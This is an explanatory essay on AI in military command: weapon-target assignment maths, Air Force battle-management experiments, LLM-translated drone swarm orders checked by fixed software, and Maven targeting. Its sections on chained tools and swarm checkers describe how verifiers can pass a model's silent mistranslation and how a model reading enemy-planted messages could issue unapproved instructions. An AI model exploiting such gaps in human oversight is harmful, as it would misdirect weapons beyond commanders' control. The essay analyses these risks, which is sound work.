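minimise Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

Here i numbers the weapons and j numbers the targets. V_j is the value of target j, meaning how much harm it will do if it survives. p_ij is the probability that weapon i destroys target j. The decision x_ij is 1 if weapon i fires at target j and 0 if it doesn't. Each weapon can fire only once, so its x_ij add up to at most 1. Σ_j means adding over all targets, and Π_i means multiplying over all weapons.

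Each weapon that fires at target j multiplies the target's chance of survival by 1 − p_ij. The other weapons have an exponent of zero, so they multiply it by 1. The product is therefore the probability that target j survives everything fired at it, and multiplying that by V_j gives the expected loss from that target.

Suppose a ship has three interceptors and faces two incoming missiles. Each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying whichever missile it is fired at. The first missile has a value of 10 and the second a value of 6. There are four ways to divide the interceptors if the ship fires them all:

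| Interceptors fired at first and second missile | Expected loss if the values are 10 and 6 | Expected loss if the values are 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 6.27 | 20.27 |
| 2 and 1 | 2.70 | 6.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.54 | 4.80 |
| 0 and 3 | 10.16 | 10.54 |

With values of 10 and 6, the ship does best to fire two interceptors at the first missile and one at the second, which leaves an expected loss of 10 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7. If the second missile's value rises above 10, the best split reverses, even though the interceptors' accuracy hasn't changed. Somebody has to decide whether a missile heading for a barracks counts for more than one heading for a radar, and the algorithm can't check that judgment.

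The formula also leaves out future attacks. Every extra shot lowers the expected loss, so the best solution always fires every weapon. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, point out that real defenders don't do this, and suggest adding the cost of each weapon to the formula. In the example, firing the third interceptor cuts the expected loss by 2.1, from 4.8 to 2.7. If the ship kept it for a single attacker the next day, it would cut the expected loss then by 0.7 times that attacker's value. Holding it back is therefore better if the next attacker is certain to come and is worth more than 3, both of which a commander would also have to estimate.

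Multiplying the survival chances assumes that the interceptors fail independently. If they do, two interceptors with a 0.7 chance each of hitting the first missile leave it a 9% chance of survival. But if whatever makes one miss, such as cloud or jamming, always makes the other miss too, the missile's chance of survival is 30%, the same as with one interceptor.

### Solving large cases

When all the weapons are identical, an easy method is to fire each one where it reduces the loss most. In the example, the first interceptor saves 7 if fired at the first missile. The next saves 4.2 at the second missile, and the last saves another 2.1 at the first missile.

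This method can fail badly when the weapons differ. Suppose two attackers are each worth 10. Weapon A destroys the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8. Weapon B destroys the first with probability 0.8 but the second with probability only 0.1. The method assigns A to the first attacker, because that shot reduces the expected loss the most, and leaves B for the second. The expected loss is then 10. Assigning A to the second attacker and B to the first would reduce it to 4.

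Trying every combination would avoid this mistake, but there are too many for a computer to check. Twenty weapons and 20 targets allow 20^20 assignments, or about 10^26. A computer checking a billion a second would need over 3 billion years. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

Most cases are much easier than the worst one if the solver first restates the problem. Pytlak and colleagues say that the plain version of a 200-by-200 problem takes at least several tens of minutes, because the expected loss doesn't change linearly as weapons are added. The restated version uses "patterns", each a set of weapons fired at one target. The computer can calculate the expected loss from each pattern in advance, so choosing one pattern for each target, with no weapon used twice, is a linear problem.

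There are far too many patterns to list, so the solver starts with a few. It finds the best mixture of them, temporarily allowing fractions, and uses it to calculate a value for each weapon that reflects how much that weapon is needed elsewhere. Then it searches for a new pattern that would reduce the loss by more than the combined value of the weapons it uses, and adds it to the list. The solver repeats these steps until no such pattern exists, then removes any remaining fractions by splitting the problem into cases, much as the tools that verify neural networks do.

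On a desktop computer, the fastest method tested solved a problem with 400 weapons and 400 targets in about half a second, and one with 10,000 of each in about three minutes. Problems with more weapons than targets can take much longer. With 5,000 targets, the method took 22 seconds for 5,000 weapons but nearly 20 minutes for 7,500. An air defence crew faces much smaller problems, and the method solved one with 80 weapons and 80 targets in about 0.02 seconds.

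So computation is no longer the obstacle. The solver depends on a list of targets, their values and the hit probabilities, and if any of these is wrong, it will solve the wrong problem optimally. If it were given a false track like the one in Iraq in 2003, it would assign the best available missile to that track.

### Firing, looking and firing again

Defenders who have enough time can fire some of their weapons, see what they hit, and fire the rest at whatever survived. An exact plan has to cover every possible set of survivors, and 100 targets have about 10^30 of those. Pytlak and colleagues use a shortcut in which a solver plans all the remaining rounds as if nothing would change. The defenders carry out only the first round, and the solver then plans again with the actual survivors.

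Each simulation had three rounds of fire, and each case was run 200 times. With 400 weapons against 400 targets, checking between rounds which targets had survived roughly halved the expected value of the surviving targets, from about 2,460 to about 1,300. About 40 targets survived either way, but those that survived with checking were less valuable. With 40 weapons against 20 targets, checking cut the expected loss from about 20 to zero. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, there was no clear gain, probably because a defender with so few weapons rarely fires two at the same target, so checking first saves no weapons.

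These simulations favored the defender. No new attackers appeared after the first round, and the defender always knew which targets it had destroyed. In real combat, the attackers might also arrive before the second round.

### Thirteen decisions

In an air operation, the target list, the values and the probabilities come from a series of other decisions. In 2022 an Air Force team began writing these decisions down in what it now calls the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) explains that the model divides all of command and control into 52 "subfunctions", each made up of one choice that a person makes and the information needed to make it. Thirteen of them belong to battle management, and each leads into the next.

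These decisions are familiar despite their awkward names. "Perceive actionable entity" means deciding whether an object of interest should become a target. "Match effectors" means choosing the best available weapon against it, which is close to the assignment problem. "Generate battle courses of action" means building a plan around that choice, with the tankers, jammers and reconnaissance aircraft it needs. *Air Force Pursues ABMS Modeling Effort*, from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, lists parsing orders and plans, searching an area and applying priorities among the others. Applying priorities would have to supply something like the values in the formula.

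The Air Force hopes to have a "microservice", a small program with one job, for each subfunction of battle management. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, concedes in Brown's *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war* that there is no "mathematical solution for war", but he complains that calling battle management an art ends a conversation to which science could contribute. In his scheme, machines make the routine, data-heavy decisions, and people make those that need moral judgment.

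This directly challenges the premise that coordination in war is too open-ended for narrow systems, and it resembles the technologist Eric Drexler's case for many bounded services. The challenge succeeds only if each decision is specific enough for a program to make well and the programs work when combined. The 2025 experiments tested the first condition.

### DASH-1 and DASH-2: fast plans and missing weather

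The Air Force calls the experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. They are held at an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas so that companies can take part without security clearances. Battle managers first work through a simulated fight with their usual tools while software developers watch, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025). The developers then have about two weeks to write a program for one subfunction, with regular trial runs and advice from the battle managers.

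After the first sprint, in April 2025, the Air Force announced that the tools had made decisions seven times faster. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that crews dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, and that the software made about as many errors as people did. But the crews had first worked through a similar scenario without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

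The second sprint, in July, was about matching weapons to targets. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave a figure of sixteen times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The two figures presumably measure different things, and either speed is more than a crew could use.

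Not all of the software's plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A tool could recommend a weapon with an infrared seeker on a cloudy day, when clouds can blind the seeker. An officer who doesn't know how the seeker works could easily approve that plan.

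In the formula, this is an error in p_ij. Suppose one of the ship's three interceptors has an infrared seeker, and cloud cuts its chance of a hit from 0.7 to 0.1. A solver without data on the cloud treats all three as identical and reports an expected loss of 2.7 wherever it assigns the infrared one. The true expected loss is 4.5 if that interceptor is one of the two fired at the first missile, and 6.3 if it is the only one fired at the second.

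Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the sprints, told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force had given the developers no weather variables. A human planner would have considered the weather without a reminder. This ordinary kind of brittleness is easy to fix once someone notices it, but it is unclear how many other variables would be overlooked in a real war.

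The number of solutions the software generated is a weaker result than it looks. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to read one tool's output. Only about 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, a rate at which about 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid. Ohlund said that a single correction would have raised the rate above 90%.

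The quality of the options at the top of the list therefore matters most. The tools ranked their recommendations and often gave reasons. Airmen told DefenseScoop that this helped them decide, and that the lists included ships, satellites and Army missile batteries they would not have thought of. One also said he lacked the training to use the other services' weapons fully. That lack of training makes a tool more useful to him, but also makes him less likely to notice when it is wrong.

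### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

In the third sprint, in September 2025, people and software produced complete courses of action. Teams from six companies and one from the Air Force built the tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action were "viable and tactically valid". The best tool scored 97%, and the software could produce a plan in under a minute, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

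This is the most impressive number in the series, but Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons to treat it with caution, in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems. Most of the participants had trained for air operations, and they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and jamming. One had two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked without their normal networks and performance data, which are classified. Instead they had about 20 pages of documents, parts of which they forgot or misremembered under pressure. A score of 48% in these conditions is weak evidence of how an experienced staff would do at its usual work.

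The best tool relied on its team, which had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. In a war, somebody would have to do this continuously, with late and contradictory information. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff added closed airfields and delays by hand.

The 97% is also the best score among several tools, and the best score in a group tends to overstate the true success rate because luck helps decide which tool comes first. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the number of plans used to calculate the percentages. If the tool produced 33 plans and one was bad, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 84% to 99.9%.

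Even so, this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The software had the same briefing as the people and much less time, and battle managers find it difficult to keep 20 pages of detail in mind under pressure. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (confidently invented facts). First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her claim is more modest than the 97% figure and may be a better guide to how officers would use the tools. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operations.

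### What kind of software it was

The Air Force has kept the companies anonymous, so outsiders don't know what kind of program scored 97%. It could have been an optimiser like the ones that solve the assignment problem, a language model, or a combination of the two.

At least some entrants used language models. Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force* reports that Raft, which has identified itself as a participant, said its system combined AI agents with "limited and large language models". The system took in simulated radar, data-link, chat and voice feeds, identified threats and gave tasks to friendly aircraft, with people overseeing it. Ohlund's warning, in Henley's account, that language models may not know military jargon and acronyms also suggests that entrants used them.

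Each tool did one job and could only recommend, so the tools were narrow in task and authority, but their underlying software may not have been narrow. The published results are consistent with the winner being either a purpose-built optimiser or a language model with one job and carefully prepared inputs. If it was an optimiser, DASH-3 is good evidence for narrow software. If it was a language model, the result instead supports the idea that people can use a general-purpose model reliably by restricting what they ask of it.

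### Linking the tools in 2026

In May 2026, in a two-week experiment called MASH, the Air Force for the first time linked several tools for deciding what to act against, which weapon to use and what plan to build around it. The second tool received a list of possible effects and ranked the weapons or other capabilities that could achieve each one. The third added the support that each pairing of effect and capability would need while the plan was carried out, as Henley explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

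Each simulation used three tools from different developers. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory had built an "orchestrator", a program that passes data between the tools and makes sure they use the same terms for the same things. This was an advance, because the developers had struggled with incompatible data in 2025. The orchestrator also lets the Air Force replace one company's tool without rebuilding the rest.

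The results are much vaguer than those of DASH-3. One battle manager said the team could now do five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was continuing and that "initial trends" showed much faster decisions. He gave no figure for how many of the linked plans were valid, which would show whether errors had built up along the chain.

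In another DASH sprint later in the year, a Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the fight. New software measured the crew's performance in each run, so developers could see immediately whether their tools had helped. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* calls the result a significant acceleration but gives no accuracy figures either.

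### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose the Air Force had a tool for each of the 13 battle-management decisions, and each tool was right 97% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 13 would be right about 67% of the time (0.97^13). Under the same assumptions, the three tools in MASH would all be right about 91% of the time.

For the whole chain to reach 97%, each tool would have to be right about 99.77% of the time, which means failing about once in 430 attempts. By the 3/p rule, testers would need nearly 1,300 trials of each tool without a failure to show this with 95% confidence.

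These numbers are only an illustration. The 97% comes from the best tool at a single step, and some of the other 12 steps may be easier. The tools' errors may also not be independent. If each tool stays 97% reliable as part of the chain, the chain's success rate could range from 61%, if the tools always fail on different problems, to 97%, if they all fail on the same difficult ones.

That condition may well not hold. The best tool in DASH-3 got its score on data that people had cleaned and arranged. In a chain, most of its inputs would come from other programs and would include their mistakes. If the first tool labels a fishing boat as a missile launcher, the second can choose a good weapon against missile launchers and the third can plan a sound attack, with neither making an error of its own. The orchestrator would not catch the mistake, because all three tools would define "missile launcher"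 the same way.

Human staffs show that multiplying the success rates of each step doesn't always predict how often the whole plan succeeds. If people got each of 13 steps right only 48% of the time, and never corrected one another, they would complete about one plan in 14,000. Real staffs do better, partly because most of their work is more familiar than the DASH-3 problems and partly because they go back to earlier steps. An officer who can't find a sensible weapon for a target may ask whether it really is a target. A chain of programs that only passes results forward can't recheck earlier steps like this unless its designers build in a way to do so.

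### Whether checks between the steps repair this

The natural remedy is to check each result before passing it on. If a check catches a share c of a tool's errors, and a retry after a rejection is right 97% of the time, each step succeeds with probability 0.97 + 0.03 × c × 0.97. Catching half of all errors raises the success rate of the 13-step chain from 67% to 82%, and catching 90% raises it to 95%.

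Good checks can undo most of the damage, but this calculation assumes that the second attempt has a fresh chance of being right. A program that always gives the same output for the same input will repeat its mistake, so the second attempt needs a different program, a person or new information.

Checks also slow planning when they reject good work. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of correct results, nearly half of all plans will be stopped at least once by mistake. If a person has to resolve each case at the pace of the human staffs in 2025, much of the AI's speed advantage will be lost.

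Checks can catch more errors at some steps than at others. Checks on fuel, range and crossing flight paths could be very reliable. The judgments that are hardest to check, such as whether an object is hostile, come early in the chain, so a mistake there affects every later step.

A rule that rejects weapons with infrared seekers in cloud is easy to write, but a developer who had thought of it would probably have put it in the planning tool already. If the same people write the tool and the check from the same list of considerations, both will tend to miss the same things, and the 90% in the calculation would be far too optimistic for the errors that matter most. A check by a second team with its own data would be better, though both teams in an experiment like DASH would still start from the same briefing.

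Checking each step separately would also miss conflicts between steps, like those in Richard and colleagues' example of three planning agents. Simulating the whole plan could expose such conflicts, and software that produces a plan in under a minute might leave time to do so.

In response to these problems, Claude told Breaking Defense that "for the foreseeable future" a human would have to make sure that the plans were viable, and make the decision. The DASH-3 result makes this less reassuring, because the people who would check the plans belong to the same group whose own plans were valid less than half the time. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but someone who has never worked with jammers will struggle to do either. And if 97% of the plans are good, the checker will see only about one bad plan in 33, which encourages automation bias.

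Firing in rounds provides a check between steps, probably the best kind, because defenders can see what actually happened to the targets before firing again. But this helped only when they had enough weapons left to act on what they saw. Similarly, catching an error in a planning chain helps only if there is time to plan again, so faster planning may be most valuable if commanders use some of the time saved for checking.

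They would also need to know what counts as an error. Ohlund says in Henley's report that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems in which people have to decide "when there is no perfect answer". Two experienced officers may disagree about whether a plan for such a problem is valid, so a figure like 97% would mainly measure how often the software agreed with whoever marked its plans.

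## Language models that direct drone swarms through fixed controllers

The Air Force hasn't disclosed which of its planning tools contained a language model. A Pentagon contest for drone software gives language models a more clearly defined job. A commander gives an order in ordinary speech, a language model rewrites it as a formal instruction, and narrow software checks the instruction and flies the drones. Using a general-purpose model means nobody has to list in advance every way a commander might phrase an order, while the narrow software is supposed to keep the system under control.

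### The Pentagon's prize contest

The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announces a contest to build an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch input into commands for many kinds of unmanned vehicle. The contest opened on 13 January 2026 with up to $100 million in awards. The Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit (which brings commercial technology into the US military) and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (part of US Special Operations Command) organise it. Companies work in a series of sprints and drop out if they fail one.

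Remote control currently takes at least one trained operator per drone for all but the most basic tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*. The contest guidance gives examples of orders the software must handle. A program that recognizes only fixed phrases could probably handle "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". Another order tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for new orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". People can phrase a conditional order like that in many ways, which is the main reason to use a language model.

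NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes the contest's five phases. The first involves only software, and later ones use real vehicles in the air and at sea. The Pentagon's description of the later phases includes "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) points out that coordinating a military swarm is harder than drone light shows make it look. Drones in a show usually follow programmed routes under central control, while those in a military swarm have to share information and adapt to losses, often without GPS or a reliable radio link.

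Most of what is known about the entrants comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources and documents it has seen. The Pentagon picked OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, among others, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. OpenAI is a partner in two teams, one led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition. Anthropic applied unsuccessfully, for reasons Bloomberg couldn't establish. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's application succeeded but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of resources.

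The entrants plan different roles for their language models. OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Anthropic proposed that its model, Claude, translate the commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, but not choose targets. SpaceX and xAI are expected to work on every part of the project, though it is unclear how much of that work a language model would do. Several defence officials wanted to restrict generative AI to translation, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

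The organisers planned a six-month contest. Ten months after the launch, the Pentagon said it would publish the results once the contest was complete, as Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports. So there are no public figures on how often any entrant's software carries out an order correctly.

In January the Pentagon released a video of one apparently related test, in which a "brain" drone led three others in an attack on three simulated tanks. The video's narrator said the lead drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

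### From a spoken order to a flight path

A commander with six unarmed drones might say, "Watch the bridge with two drones, keep clear of the hospital, and stay there unless a threat crosses Line Bravo."

*CommandSwarm* (2026), a research system for robot swarms, first turns spoken commands into text. It then translates each spoken or typed command into a single English sentence, and a separate classifier rejects commands that are unsafe or unrelated to the swarm's work.

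Next, the language model rewrites the sentence as a structured task. For the bridge order, the result might look like this:

| Field | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Action | Observe |
| Place | Bridge, 8 km east and 6 km north of the launch site |
| Number of drones | 2 |
| Forbidden zone | Within 1 km of the hospital, which is 4 km east and 3.5 km north |
| Continue until | A threat crosses Line Bravo |
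| Then | Follow the threat |

Researchers often use a planning language called PDDL for this step. As *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains, a PDDL description has two parts. The "domain" lists the available actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. The "problem" lists the objects, the starting situation, and the goal. An ordinary planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

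Temporal logic is another option, and it suits orders about what must always or never happen. With F for "at some time", G for "at all times" and ¬ for "not", part of the bridge order becomes:

F(at bridge) ∧ G(¬in hospital zone)

A drone satisfies this formula if it reaches the bridge at some point and never enters the zone.

Some designs tightly limit the model's output. In *SkySim* (2026), a simulator for drone swarms, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro can produce only a list of target coordinates, one set for each drone, and never controls a motor. Fixed code reads the list and rejects anything in the wrong format.

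In the third step, a checker compares the task with what the drones are allowed and able to do. *CommandSwarm* checks every instruction against a closed list of swarm actions. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that a plausible plan may also need more energy than a robot has left, put events in the wrong order, or use equipment already committed to another job. Its system treats the language model as "a proposal source rather than an authority", so each proposal takes effect only after it passes fixed checks.

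The fourth step allocates drones to the task. Suppose the route is 10.4 km long and the drones fly at 60 km/h. The round trip takes about 21 minutes, so a drone with 40 minutes of battery can watch the bridge for about 19 minutes, and one with 25 minutes can watch for only about 4. The allocator therefore sends two well-charged drones. Choosing them is a much smaller version of the assignment problem that solvers already handle in a fraction of a second.

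Finally, each drone's autopilot follows its route, and a run-time guard can override commands that would cause a collision. The language model has no role in these last two steps.

### Errors the checker can and cannot catch

Suppose the model also proposes a route, and the route is a straight line from the launch site to the bridge. Both ends of the line are more than 4 km from the hospital, so a program that checked only the endpoints would approve it. A proper checker calculates the shortest distance between the hospital and the whole line:

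|6 × 4 − 8 × 3.5| / 10 = 0.4 km

The checker rejects the route because it passes less than the required 1 km from the hospital. A planner can then send the drones through a point 5 km east and 2 km north, which keeps them at least 1.7 km from the hospital and adds only 0.4 km to the trip. The checker needs no understanding of hospitals. Engineers could prove that its geometry is right, but it still needs a map with the hospital in the correct place.

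The last line of the structured task contains a different kind of mistake. The commander never said what the drones should do if a threat crossed Line Bravo, so the model added "Follow the threat", but the commander wanted the drones to come home. The instruction passes every check because following is a permitted action, the area beyond the bridge is open to drones, and the batteries have enough charge.

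Temporal logic shows exactly where the gap is. The last part of the order becomes:

(stay at bridge) W (threat crosses Line Bravo)

The symbol W ("weak until") means that the drones must stay until the threat crosses, or indefinitely if it never does. The formula doesn't restrict what they do afterwards, so a verifier would accept following the threat, flying home or, if the drones were armed and the list of permitted actions included it, attacking.

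"With two drones" is ambiguous too. The drones could watch the bridge at the same time, giving 19 minutes of observation from two angles, or one after the other, giving 38 minutes from one angle. Both options are feasible and legal. A human operator who knew why the commander cared about the bridge could probably guess which was right.

### How often translations are wrong

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) reports these two kinds of failure separately. It tested three language models on missions in varied scenes. The model turned each mission into a task plan and formal specifications, and a conventional tool then tried to compute controls that satisfied them. With GPT-5, the best of the three models, the tool found feasible controls for 91.4% of the missions. Scripts and human inspectors then compared the controls with the original wording, and 87.9% of all missions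 passed this stricter test.

The gap of 3.5 percentage points is small for most purposes, and the paper treats it that way, but these failures matter more to a commander than the others. In the 8.6% of missions without feasible controls, the drones would not have moved, and the commander would have known to try again. In another 3.5%, or about one in 26 of the missions that passed the feasibility test, the system ran correctly but did the wrong thing. At that rate, a commander who had 40 orders accepted in a day could expect one or two to go wrong without warning.

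GPT-5 came out in 2025, and newer models would probably do better. Older models did far worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites the Planetarium benchmark, where nearly all of the models' PDDL was correct in form but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. A checker that tested only form would have passed most of the wrong translations.

Better models may not remove the remaining errors, because some come from how people word their orders. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six current models translate video game testers' informally written goals. They found significant progress, and traced occasional failures to ambiguous language and limits in the formal description of the game. A more capable model can detect that an order is ambiguous, but it still has to request clarification or guess what was meant.

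The second cause is that the engineers who write the formal description can leave out a requirement. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) includes a task in which a robot must move a red box before it can pick up the nearest blue one. The PDDL description did not state this, and most of the methods that used a language model only for the PDDL part of the plan struggled. A checker that relied on the same description would have approved their faulty plans.

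That study also gives a good reason to restrict the model to translation. It tested each method on 50 problems for each type of task. Across all the tasks, planners without a language model succeeded more often and were much faster than those with one. Having the model write the domain description led to poor planning in every case. Stronger models may since have narrowed the gap in accuracy, but a conventional planner would still be easier to test.

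Adding checks does help with execution. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested six models on four kinds of drone-swarm mission. The models worked most reliably when they could act only through "typed" tools, which accept only inputs of a defined kind, and run-time guardrails made the missions more robust. In *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026), every command goes through four checks, and the model receives the reason for any failure so that it can plan differently. Such feedback can correct a route through a forbidden zone but not the order to follow the threat, because that order passes every check.

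One way to catch such mistakes is to translate the order twice. *As You Wish* (2026), a paper on farm robots, uses one language model to write the mission plan and another process, also based on a language model, to write temporal-logic requirements for it. A third model then does the verification without having seen the earlier work. If two translations each went wrong 4% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only about once in 600 orders. But independence is doubtful when an order is ambiguous, because two models trained on similar text may well fill the gap with the same guess, and the check would then miss the mistake.

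### How much control the restriction gives

The checker limits the damage to what the worst permitted instruction can do. If the list contains only "observe", "hold" and "return", a bad translation wastes time and batteries and may leave a bridge unwatched. People can control such a system quite well without knowing anything about the language model's internals. If the list includes "attack", the worst permitted instruction is an attack on the wrong target, and the same checker offers much less protection. The Pentagon's contest moves from the first kind of list towards the second as it progresses.

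For armed drones, then, much of the risk shifts to the translation of orders, where it is hard to measure. Testers can automatically run the geometry check on millions of routes, but to test translation they need people who can say what each order meant. By the 3/p rule, showing that fewer than one accepted order in a thousand is wrong would require people to check about 3,000 accepted orders and find no mistakes.

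Human drone pilots can misunderstand orders too, so the fair comparison is between the language model's error rate and theirs. But a pilot's misunderstanding usually misdirects one drone, while a model that translates an order badly can misdirect the whole swarm.

Soldiers deal with this problem on the radio by repeating orders back, and an orchestrator could do the same. Fixed code should produce the repetition by converting the structured task into plain words. If the language model wrote it, it might repeat what the commander had said and leave out what the model had added to the task. A display reading "If a threat crosses Line Bravo, both drones will follow it" would expose the mistake in seconds. Reading it would also take up some of the time the software is meant to save, and automation bias could lead commanders to approve it without reading it.

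Conditional orders most need this check, because their mistakes stay hidden until the condition is met. Two drones circling the right bridge look the same on a screen whether their next instruction is to follow or to return. By the time the threat appears, jamming may have cut the link. The contest guidance covers lost connections and requires the system to show operators how much contact they really have, "preventing false assumptions of control". This helps commanders know when they can't intervene, but it doesn't let them correct the order.

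Splitting the system in two helps when the link fails, because once the model has written the instruction, narrow software on the drones can carry it out without contacting the model. This could matter for OpenAI's partners, since the orchestrator may eventually have to work without the cloud, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, as NDTV describes it, is for classified cloud systems. But without the model, the drones can respond only to events the original instruction covered.

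According to Breaking Defense, the organisers also want the orchestrator to adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask a human. If narrow software does the adapting, engineers have to specify the possible responses beforehand, which brings back the brittleness that the language model was meant to fix. If the language model does it, the model is no longer just a translator. It would read sensor reports and messages during the fight, some of which an enemy might have planted, and issue instructions that no commander had given. The checker would still keep the drones out of the hospital zone, but nobody would have approved the rest of the plan.

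Designers can reduce the risk by not using speech input for the most dangerous choices. The contest already allows touch input, so a commander could describe a formation or a search pattern aloud but mark each target on a map. The language model could not then choose or change a target, and the fixed software could block any attack on an unmarked target. The commander would still depend on the map's information to mark the right object.

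## Targeting software in the 2026 war on Iran

US forces now mark many of their targets on a map in the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. They relied on it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven combines several narrow programs with a general-purpose language model, so the war offers some evidence about which of them targeting required. On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab, and people still disagree about whether the software contributed.

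### How Maven works

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces the software to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting units. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and perhaps 80,000 a year later.

Maven starts with data feeds, which can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command (CENTCOM) drew on 179 sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. Analysts used to consult these sources on separate systems, and sometimes in printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it.

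Narrow image-recognition models, often trained to find particular kinds of object, then search the pictures. They put a yellow box around each possible target for an analyst to confirm or reject. People could not look at every picture themselves. An executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

The detections appear on a live map shared by all users, along with friendly forces and civilian populations. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, which is a small version of the assignment problem. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

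None of this requires a general-purpose model. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the best US targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of over 2,000. Anthropic's Claude was the first model from a leading AI company on classified networks, and Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Claude there. So most of the reduction in staff probably came from the narrow programs and from having all the data in one place.

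### What the language model added

Maven uses language models through a separate Palantir product called AIP. Users can ask the system questions in ordinary English, analyse documents they upload, and build assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, says language models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. An unnamed official at the same agency said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

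The model in use when the war began was reportedly Claude, although Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on its use. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) quotes a declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that a version of xAI's Grok also runs in Maven and supports missions "including targeting". The government filed the declaration in June to defend an xAI data centre against a lawsuit, so it had a reason to stress how much it needed the company. The quoted statement does not establish whether Maven was using Grok on the first day of the war.

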